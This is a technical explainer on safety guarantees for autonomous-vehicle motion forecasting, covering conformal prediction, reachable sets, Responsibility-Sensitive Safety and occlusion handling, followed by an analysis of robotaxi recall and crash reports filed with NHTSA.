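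The proof ranks the next, still unknown error together with the 99 old ones. If the 100 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is as likely as any other, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The new case falls inside the circle if its error is among the 95 smallest, which has a probability of 95%. This holds however bad the predictor is, because a poor one gets a larger circle.

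A planner needs the circles to contain the vehicle at every future step at once. The *union bound* limits the chance that any circle fails, because the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. For ten steps and a 5% overall failure rate, each step is allowed 0.5%. The formula then needs at least 199 cases to give a finite radius, and with exactly 199 the radius is the largest error among them. With 198, the radius would have to be the 199th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity.

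The union bound is wasteful because a forecast that is wrong at one step is usually wrong at the next. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead score each case by its largest error over all steps, after dividing each error by a typical size for that step. This leaves only one failure rate to control, so 19 cases are enough for a 5% rate.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true coverage of any one radius varies by about 2 percentage points either way. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a correction for bad luck in the calibration set, which raises the percentile from 1 − δ to

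1 − δ + √( ln(1/β) / 2K )

where β is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With 1,000 cases and 10% for both δ and β, the radius is the 93.4th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. With fewer than 135 cases, the corrected percentile is so high that the radius is infinite.

### How a planner uses the regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner around these circles. If the ego vehicle must stay at least ε metres from a pedestrian, the planner requires

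distance to the predicted position ≥ ε + C

at every future step, where C is that step's radius. Whenever the pedestrian is within C of the forecast, the real distance is at least ε.

The planner computes a new plan at every step and carries out only its first command. Safety for the whole drive therefore depends on the one-step-ahead forecasts, and the proof divides the allowed failure probability δ among them. The proof also assumes that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step, which may be impossible when the prediction regions are large.

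In a simulated crowd, the circles contained all the pedestrians for the whole 20 steps in 498 of 500 tests (99.6%), above the guaranteed 95%. In the CARLA simulator, a car driving through a junction with four pedestrians broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs, within the theorem's 5% limit.

Lindemann and colleagues write that this result confirms the theorem, but they had departed from it to keep the car moving. They calculated the regions for 30 steps although each drive had 60, used the smallest radius found at any time for each distance ahead, and let the planner violate the constraint with a penalty. The single violation is an encouraging test result, but the proof doesn't cover the system they tested.

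The failure rates of conformal prediction are also far higher than road safety allows. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. A conformal region with a one-in-a-million failure rate needs at least 999,999 calibration cases, and with that minimum its radius is the largest error in the calibration set. Conformal prediction is better suited to setting sensible safety margins than to certifying that a car is safe.

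### When calibration data differ from the road

The method works on familiar traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used it to rescale the ellipses that two motorway predictors put around their forecasts, and coverage came close to the 95% target. But earlier tests showed that errors grow in new cities, so a radius calibrated in Pittsburgh would probably be too small in Singapore.

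*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports that coverage survives such shifts, but its two tests are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, networks trained on four pedestrian scenes made forecasts in a fifth, and coverage averaged 90.9% against a target of 90%. However, the researchers had calibrated on half of the fifth scene's test data, so the calibration and test cases came from the same place.

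The other test calibrated on nuScenes vehicles slower than 5 m/s and evaluated on faster ones. Coverage rose to 99.8%, so the regions were larger than necessary. The paper attributes this to the straighter paths of fast vehicles. The reverse shift would be dangerous, because regions calibrated on fast vehicles would be too small for slow ones and coverage would fall below 90%.

Several repairs exist, and each needs some knowledge of the shift. *Weighted* conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes, counts each calibration case in proportion to

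w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If roundabouts make up 2% of the calibration data and 10% of traffic in the new city, each roundabout case gets a weight of five. A developer must know these proportions in advance. Drivers in the new city must also respond to the same scene in the same way as drivers in the calibration data, which does not hold for cases like Taiwanese scooter riders who turn left in two stages.

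*Robust* versions enlarge the region to cover any shift up to a stated size. *A Unified Perspective* allows a fraction ρ of cases to change arbitrarily and the errors in the rest to grow by up to η metres. The correction adds ρ to the percentile and η to the radius. With the 1,000 cases from before, ρ = 3% and η = 0.5 metres, the radius is the 96.4th percentile plus half a metre. If ρ exceeds about 6.5%, the radius is infinite. The method gives developers no way to determine ρ and η for a city where the car has never driven.

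Rahaman and colleagues reduce the shift before correcting for it. They train a diffusion model to generate calibration data for a condition the car can observe, such as traffic density, and enlarge the regions to allow for the difference between synthetic and real traffic. In their crowd simulations, the original method of Lindemann and colleagues led to more safety violations when conditions changed. The diffusion-based approach requires someone to have identified the relevant condition beforehand.

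*Adaptive* conformal prediction needs no estimate of the shift, because it adjusts the region as the car drives:

δ(next) = δ(now) + γ (δ(target) − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the vehicle left its region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers δ by 1.9 percentage points, which enlarges the next region, and each success raises it by 0.1. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applied this method to motion planning, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the regions as shields that a planner updates while it runs.

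The guarantee covers only the long-run average, as Rahaman and colleagues point out. Over an hour of driving, a 5% miss rate is 3 minutes, and all of those misses could come at one busy junction. The update also needs the vehicle's true position afterwards, so it can't be made for a van that disappears behind a lorry.

### When the car's own plan changes the traffic

Lindemann and colleagues assumed that the ego vehicle's movements do not affect anyone else. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when they do in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. In their simulation, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the predictor forecasts a straight path. A small calibrated radius lets the car pass closer, which makes the pedestrian swerve more, and the old radius no longer covers the prediction error.

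The regions were meant to contain the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs, but with a radius calibrated once and fixed at 0.54, they did so in almost none. Recalibrating after every change of plan also missed the target in the early rounds. A path outside the region does not necessarily mean a collision here, because the pedestrian is moving out of the way. A miss could be more dangerous if a driver sped up to close a gap.

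Their remedy adds a margin for the next change of plan. Let q be the radius that fits the latest data, r(now) the radius behind the current plan, and κ a bound on how strongly a change of radius affects the other road users. When the radius is shrinking, the new one must satisfy

r(next) = q + κ (r(now) − r(next))

which gives r(next) = (q + κ r(now)) / (1 + κ). In a second simulation, with small drones, the first radius was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. It settled near 1 metre after a few more rounds. In the pedestrian simulation the radius settled at 0.78, 44% larger than the one that failed, and coverage stayed at its target.

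The proof assumes a known limit on how strongly people react, and the pedestrian experiment ran every plan 1,000 times. A car that meets a driver once at a merge has neither a known limit for that driver nor repeated runs.

### When calibration tracks are too clean

Calibrating on complete tracks and then driving with incomplete ones also violates exchangeability. In the tests described earlier, cutting QCNet's history from 5 seconds to 1 raised its average error by 24%. If forecast errors are normally distributed in both directions and all grow by 24%, a circle calibrated for 95% coverage contains the vehicle's true position only 86% of the time, so the miss rate nearly triples.

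Calibrating on the car's own live tracks helps, but average coverage can still be high when coverage for short tracks is poor. If one target in ten has a short track, 68% coverage for those targets and 98% for the others averages 95%. The team can calibrate each track length separately if it has enough cases of each. Vehicles that vanish and never return are harder to include because nobody knows where they went, so the calibration data omit some of the worst cases.

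### Reachable sets

A reachable set depends on limits to movement instead of past errors. If a vehicle at speed v can accelerate at up to a and brake at up to b, then after t seconds it is between

v t − ½ b t²  and  v t + ½ a t²

metres ahead of its starting point, with the lower limit fixed once it could have stopped. For a car at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², the range is 16 to 21.5 metres after 1 second, 24 to 46 after 2, and 25 to 73.5 after 3. If the ego vehicle's path never touches the set, the two cannot collide while the limits hold. No probability is involved.

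The method also tolerates poor tracking. It needs the current position and speed but no history, and an uncertain measurement only widens the set. A speed error of 1 m/s adds 2 metres to each end of the set after 2 seconds.

Avoiding every position that other vehicles could reach makes a planner cautious. A van in the next lane that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could cross a 3.5-metre lane in 1.9 seconds, so such a planner could hardly overtake anything. Planners can rule out some of these positions by assuming that drivers obey certain rules, such as not cutting in without a gap, but the guarantee no longer holds when a driver breaks those rules.

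A planner can also limit how far ahead it needs the sets by driving normally only while it has a *fail-safe manoeuvre*, such as braking to a halt, that avoids every set until the ego vehicle has stopped. The contingency planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested instead uses reachability analysis to find the separate corridors open to the ego vehicle.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted rules that would keep a car from causing accidents without making it too timid to drive. Their rule for following another car uses the minimum distance

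d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s behind a van at 24 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

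d = 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 36 = 59.3 metres

When the gap falls below this distance, the ego vehicle must begin braking at b_min or harder within the response time. At that moment it still has just enough room for the worst case, so it never hits the van. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the proof for movement along a lane.

The guarantee depends on the chosen values. If the van can brake at 10 m/s², the distance becomes 67 metres. If it could stop instantly, the distance would be 95 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. The guarantee also depends on perception, because overestimating the van's speed by 2 m/s makes the calculated distance 6 metres too short.

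The proof also assumes that the gap was safe to begin with. Suppose the van pulls in 20 metres ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle would need 54 metres even if it did not accelerate during its response time, so it crashes unless it can steer away. Under the model, it must take an evasive manoeuvre if it can do so without causing another accident. If it cannot, the driver of the van is responsible. The theorem therefore rules out collisions that the ego vehicle causes, but it rules out all collisions only if everyone follows the rules.

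### Vehicles that the sensors have never detected

Conformal prediction draws a region around a forecast, so it offers no guarantee for an undetected vehicle, which has no forecast. The other two approaches can cover such a vehicle if the planner assumes it might be there.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that unseen space might contain a vehicle, assigns ranges to its position and speed, and computes a reachable set from those ranges. A planner using these sets had no collisions in three simulated junction scenarios. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) limits the number of imagined vehicles by placing one in each continuous hidden stretch of lane that matters to the ego vehicle, whereas hidden pedestrians could be anywhere.

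Speed must then depend on how far the car can see. With 30 metres of clear view, a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at up to about 16 m/s can stop before hitting a stationary object at the edge of its view. With 5 metres, the limit is about 5 m/s. Moving traffic is harder to allow for, because if hidden cars could be going at any speed, no junction with a blocked view would be safe to enter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let a car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed.

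On motorways, the rules make another concession by letting the ego vehicle assume that the driver of a lorry ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front. Without this assumption, the ego vehicle would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car hidden by the lorry. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and many drivers follow more closely than that. If the lorry swerves at the last moment, the ego vehicle may hit the stationary car without having broken any rule.

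Past observations can rule out some hidden vehicles. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) keeps a grid of cells where one could be and updates it at each step:

possible cells(next) = cells reachable from possible cells(now), minus the space now visibly empty

If a parked lorry hides a 12-metre strip of road, a 4.5-metre car moving at 10 m/s can stay hidden there for only 0.75 seconds. If both ends of the strip have been visible and empty for a second, any car of that length still hidden there must be slower.

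In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) extended the memory from 1 frame to 20 in eight Waymo scenes, which removed 18% of the possible hidden vehicles and 22% of the possible pedestrians. They then searched for the hidden vehicle path that would do the most harm after the ego vehicle had chosen its best response. In six scenes, they found a legal path that would cause a collision if the ego vehicle kept to its planned route, but a different manoeuvre would avoid it. They found no colliding path in the other two, but they tried only a limited number, so this does not prove that those scenes were safe.

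The behaviour of visible drivers is evidence as well. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) compares what a visible vehicle does with what it would do under different assumptions about hidden objects. Suppose a van brakes on a road that looks clear. If hidden obstacles are present 5% of the time, and drivers brake in 90% of those cases and in 2% of the others, the probability of an obstacle is

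0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 70%

The van's driver can see this lorry, but the ego vehicle cannot. By the same reasoning, if the van keeps its speed, the probability falls to about 0.5%, even when its driver is looking at a phone.

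## Recalls and crash reports from deployed fleets

Crashes on public roads show which forecasting errors occur in deployed cars. In the United States, most public evidence comes from the crash and recall reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

### From crash report to recall

A recall normally tells owners to bring in a car for repair. Robotaxi companies own their cars, and in the four main cases below the company had corrected its software before filing the recall. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the notice informed the public of an update the company had already begun to install.

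According to NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026), a manufacturer files a *Part 573 report*, named after a part of the federal regulations, after determining that its product has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard. The report is meant to cover the defect, its cause, the number of vehicles affected, a chronology and the remedy.

Many of these cases begin with a crash report. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, requires a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Reports of lesser damage are due the following month. A company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each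 breach.

The order also covers a car that contributes to a crash without touching anyone, for example by braking needlessly in front of other vehicles.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that 67 companies will report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year. Staff look for patterns in the reports and may open an investigation, request data and press for a recall. The published data cover the vehicle, the road and the crash, along with a short narrative that the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Forecasting errors are therefore easiest to find in recall reports.

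### A car that went straight on from a right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began a left turn across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes an oncoming car going about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane for buses and right turns. The software forecast that this car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard and stopped in the junction. The oncoming driver then left the lane, continued straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

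The oncoming car's lane suggested that it would turn right, but its speed of 17.9 m/s made a turn less likely. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car can take a corner with a 10-metre radius at no more than about 8 m/s (19 mph). To slow to that speed, the oncoming car would have needed about 21 metres of braking at 6 m/s². Cruise did not publish the car's distance from the junction, which would show whether it could still have turned right when the software forecast that it would.

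Cruise told NHTSA that it was reasonable to expect the other car to turn right because of the lane it was in, and the police put most of the blame on the other driver. The company disabled unprotected left turns and reduced its service area. It released new software on 6 July and gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise determined that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

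### A bus that hid its own front

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out of a stop in front of another driverless Cruise car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) sets out how the forecast went wrong:

1. The sensors detected both sections of the bus.
2. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely hid its front section.
3. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed down.
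4. The software forecast that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car began braking too late and ran into the back of the bus.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports an impact at about 10 mph that caused minor damage and no injuries. By the earlier braking calculation, a car approaching a stationary bus at 25 mph would hit it at about 10 mph if it started braking only 0.15 seconds too late.

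The sensors could still measure the rear section. Because the joint prevents the sections from moving apart, the slowing of the rear was evidence that the front was slowing too. The software gave too much weight to its forecast for the front section, which it could no longer observe, and too little to its measurements of the rear.

Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January, and it updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. It reported no other collisions from this fault in more than a million driverless miles, and its simulations rarely reproduced the collision even under very similar conditions.

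### A pickup truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, driving straight along a central turning lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned to one side, so it travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck, with part of it sticking out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

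Both collisions happened at low relative speed, neither car carried passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed them to a "persistent orientation mismatch" that made its software mispredict the pickup's motion.

Waymo did not explain how the mismatch affected the forecast. One possible explanation is that the forecast relied on a motion model like those described earlier, which move a vehicle in the direction it points. For a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and pointing 15 degrees away from its direction of travel, such a model would forecast a sideways drift of 2.6 m/s, enough to leave a 3.5-metre lane in about 1.4 seconds. A constant-velocity forecast calculated from past positions would keep the vehicle in the lane. Building a steering model into a neural network helps on unfamiliar roads but could therefore make forecasts worse for a towed vehicle.

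The second collision also shows a risk particular to fleets, because every car with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation. Here, the vehicle involved in the first collision had continued through the city. Waymo updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

### A car creeping out of a driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, hit a car that had edged out of a driveway onto a Las Vegas road. Shepardson (2025), reporting for Reuters, writes that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid the collision. Nobody was injured. Zoox wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that its software could make an "inaccurately confident" prediction that such a car would proceed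 into the robotaxi's lane.

Slowing and steering right would have avoided the other car if the forecast had been correct. But the other driver stopped, so the chosen path led towards the car.

Zoox found through simulation that the fault arose only above 40 mph. Stopping distances may explain much of this. At 25 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 10 metres, so it can stop in time if the forecast changes 20 metres before the obstacle. At 40 mph it needs 27 metres and would hit the obstacle at about 20 mph.

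The company paused all driverless operations, then resumed them two days later in areas with speeds below 40 mph. By 17 April it had updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles. It did not publish what the update changed. The new version might estimate probabilities better, prepare for both outcomes, or drive more slowly past driveways.

### Braking for collisions that were not coming

Those four recalls involve a car that hit something or stopped in its path. Two others concern unnecessary braking and the risk it poses to anyone following.

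Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers cases in which its vehicles braked unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise gave three possible causes: a wrong forecast of the follower's immediate path, less precise sensor readings because the follower was so close, and a mistaken response to something ahead. The company did not say how often each cause occurred.

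NHTSA collected data on 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, reports that the cars contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. The events include every stop above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the figures do not give a crash rate for needless braking. Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It recalled 1,194 vehicles at NHTSA's request.

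Zoox's cars had a similar fault. Its chronology for a March 2025 recall (Zoox, 2025) describes a motorcyclist in San Francisco who rode between lanes, came up quickly behind a test car and crossed behind it from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit the car. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another motorcyclist had hit a Zoox car that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it.

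The chronology describes those two crashes, but after obtaining Zoox's braking data, NHTSA counted four collisions, three of them with injuries (*ODI Resume*, 2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user. Zoox told the agency that neither fault was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor, but it still filed the recall.

Benchmarks such as nuPlan do not count collisions attributed to the following vehicle, so a predictor that causes needless braking could score well and still contribute to injuries on the road.

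### Avride's lane changes

Avride, which has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025, issued a recall in August 2026 that is harder to classify. A human supervisor always sat in the driver's seat of its cars. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could swerve, merge or change lanes without giving way to a vehicle alongside, sometimes with too little warning for the supervisor to prevent a collision. The company attributed this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

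Avride's phrase resembles Zoox's, but Avride applied it to the car's own manoeuvres and did not mention a predictor. The cause could be a wrong forecast of the neighbouring vehicle's movement, a failure to detect that vehicle, or a planner that accepted too small a gap.

Avride's remedy was to limit sideways manoeuvres and block lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict. This does not settle the question, because identifying a conflict requires some estimate of where the other vehicle will be, but a constant-velocity forecast may be enough for a car already alongside.

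NHTSA had found problems other than lane changes in the crash videos. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation in May, lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. In some crashes, the cars failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane, and in others they struck stationary objects that partly blocked it. Failing to slow for an entering vehicle could be a forecasting error, but the recall covers only the sideways manoeuvres, so Avride's account does not explain those crashes.

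### Lost motion histories

The clearest official finding about a lost history comes from a crash that killed a pedestrian. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path.

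A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so an unbroken track would have shown that she was crossing. The sensors had collected her positions, but the software's rules removed them.

A Zoox recall from May 2025 followed a crash in San Francisco in which an e-scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that, at speeds below 0.5 m/s, the software could stop detecting someone lying next to the car. A prediction model cannot forecast the movements of a person who is missing from its input.

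### How the crashes compare with the experiments

The table sorts the crashes by main fault, as far as the published accounts allow. The sorting is approximate because some crashes fit more than one category. The software in the bus crash was also overconfident, and the driver in the right-turn lane was behaving unusually as well as ambiguously.

| Crash | Main fault | Closest experiments | What they did not test |
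|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Missing data | Shortened histories | A track that keeps starting again |
| Cruise, 2023 | Missing data | Deleted neighbours and simulated occlusion | One part of a vehicle hiding another part |
| Waymo, 2023 | Unfamiliar vehicle | New cities, altered roads and rare manoeuvres | A vehicle that does not travel in the direction it points |
| Cruise, 2022 | Overconfidence between modes | Planners that use one path or several | A speeding driver who leaves a turning lane |
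| Zoox, 2025 | Overconfidence between modes | Planners that use one path or several | A car that creeps forward and stops |

In both the experiments and the missing-data crashes, software did worse when it treated an incomplete input as complete, but the crashes involved more severe data losses. The short-history tests left QCNet at least half a second of positions, whereas Uber's software could return to an almost empty history several times in a few seconds. Retraining on short tracks, which helped in those tests, could not have recovered evidence that Uber's software discarded. *ADPerf*, the Autoware simulation in which dropped detections broke a car's track, is closer to the Uber failure.

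Experiments on occlusion generally reward a system for continuing to track objects it can no longer detect. Cruise's software did this with the front section of the bus, but it kept relying on an old forecast after new evidence had contradicted it. This is the opposite risk to losing track of a hidden object. A Kalman filter would guard against it because the filter's uncertainty grows while an object is hidden, although it would also need a rule linking the two sections of the bus.

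Researchers could reproduce the Waymo failure fairly easily by rotating the recorded heading of some vehicles in Argoverse 2 by 10 or 20 degrees while leaving their positions unchanged. They could then measure how much the forecasts deteriorate. The usual tests in unfamiliar places do not isolate this fault, because towed vehicles are rare in every city.

For the Zoox crash, the standard scores could even have rewarded the forecast, as in the earlier example of the van and the lorry. If the software gave only 5% to the car stopping, and that path ended half a metre from the car's true position, the brier-minFDE would be

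0.5 + (1 − 0.05)² = 1.40

which is better than the average of 1.92 that won the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge. Even a contingency planner might not have helped, because a planner that ignores improbable paths would treat a 5% path as if it did not exist.

### What the public accounts leave out

Companies write the recall reports about their own products, and they disclose very different amounts. The cause field contains only "NR" ("not reported") in Waymo's report on the towed pickup, Cruise's report on unexpected braking and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the official form for the left-turn crash. Zoox filled in the field for its Las Vegas crash by restating the defect. None of these companies published the probabilities that its predictor gave to each path, which would show directly whether a crash happened because the predictor was overconfident or because it omitted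 a path altogether.

NHTSA does not independently verify every crash report. When commenters asked it to in 2026, the agency replied that verification would delay the reports and that staff already check police and media reports and investigate where necessary. It also declined to require reports of near misses. The public therefore usually does not learn of a wrong forecast if another driver compensates for it or the road is empty.

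A company can also be wrong when it says it has fixed a fault. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall after its cars passed stopped school buses. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the violations continued and that NHTSA is investigating. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online registry, most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Nearly a year of driving followed that date, so the update may still have helped, but it clearly did not end the violations. This fault concerned traffic rules rather than forecasting, but outsiders have no better way to check the fixes for forecasting faults.

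Many recalls do not involve forecasting another vehicle's path. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could enter motorway construction zones at speed, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) followed an incident in which a car drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), about unnecessary crossings of lane lines, is more relevant to prediction. One of several causes of the crossings was mislabelled double-parked vehicles, and a parked vehicle needs a different forecast from one waiting in a queue.

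Most importantly, the cases can't be converted into comparable rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so a company with more crashes may simply have a larger fleet. A cautious company that files after every small incident can also look worse than one that argues with the regulator.

Cruise reported one such incident, the 2022 crash, in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in 5 million. The total also includes every unprotected left turn, and in most of them no speeding car was approaching in a right-turn lane, so the chance of a wrong forecast when such a car was approaching could have been far higher.

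### Crash rates for a whole fleet

*Fortune* reported in November 2026 on Waymo's published analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is much stronger evidence about overall safety than any collection of recalls, because it includes the uneventful miles as well as the crashes. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well the human comparison matches the roads and conditions its cars drive in.

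Waymo's injury crash rate depends on the whole system, including the sensors, predictor, planner and choice of routes, so a better predictor may barely change it. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over Waymo's 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars about 194, or 82.0% fewer. If wrong forecasts caused two of those 194 and Waymo eliminated both, the reduction would rise only to 82.2%.

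For the same reason, a company could hardly use injury crashes to choose between two predictors. If a new predictor prevented a tenth of the remaining crashes, the rate would fall from 0.72 to 0.65 per million miles. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2 billion miles with each version of the software. The combined distance would be some 15 times that in Waymo's analysis.
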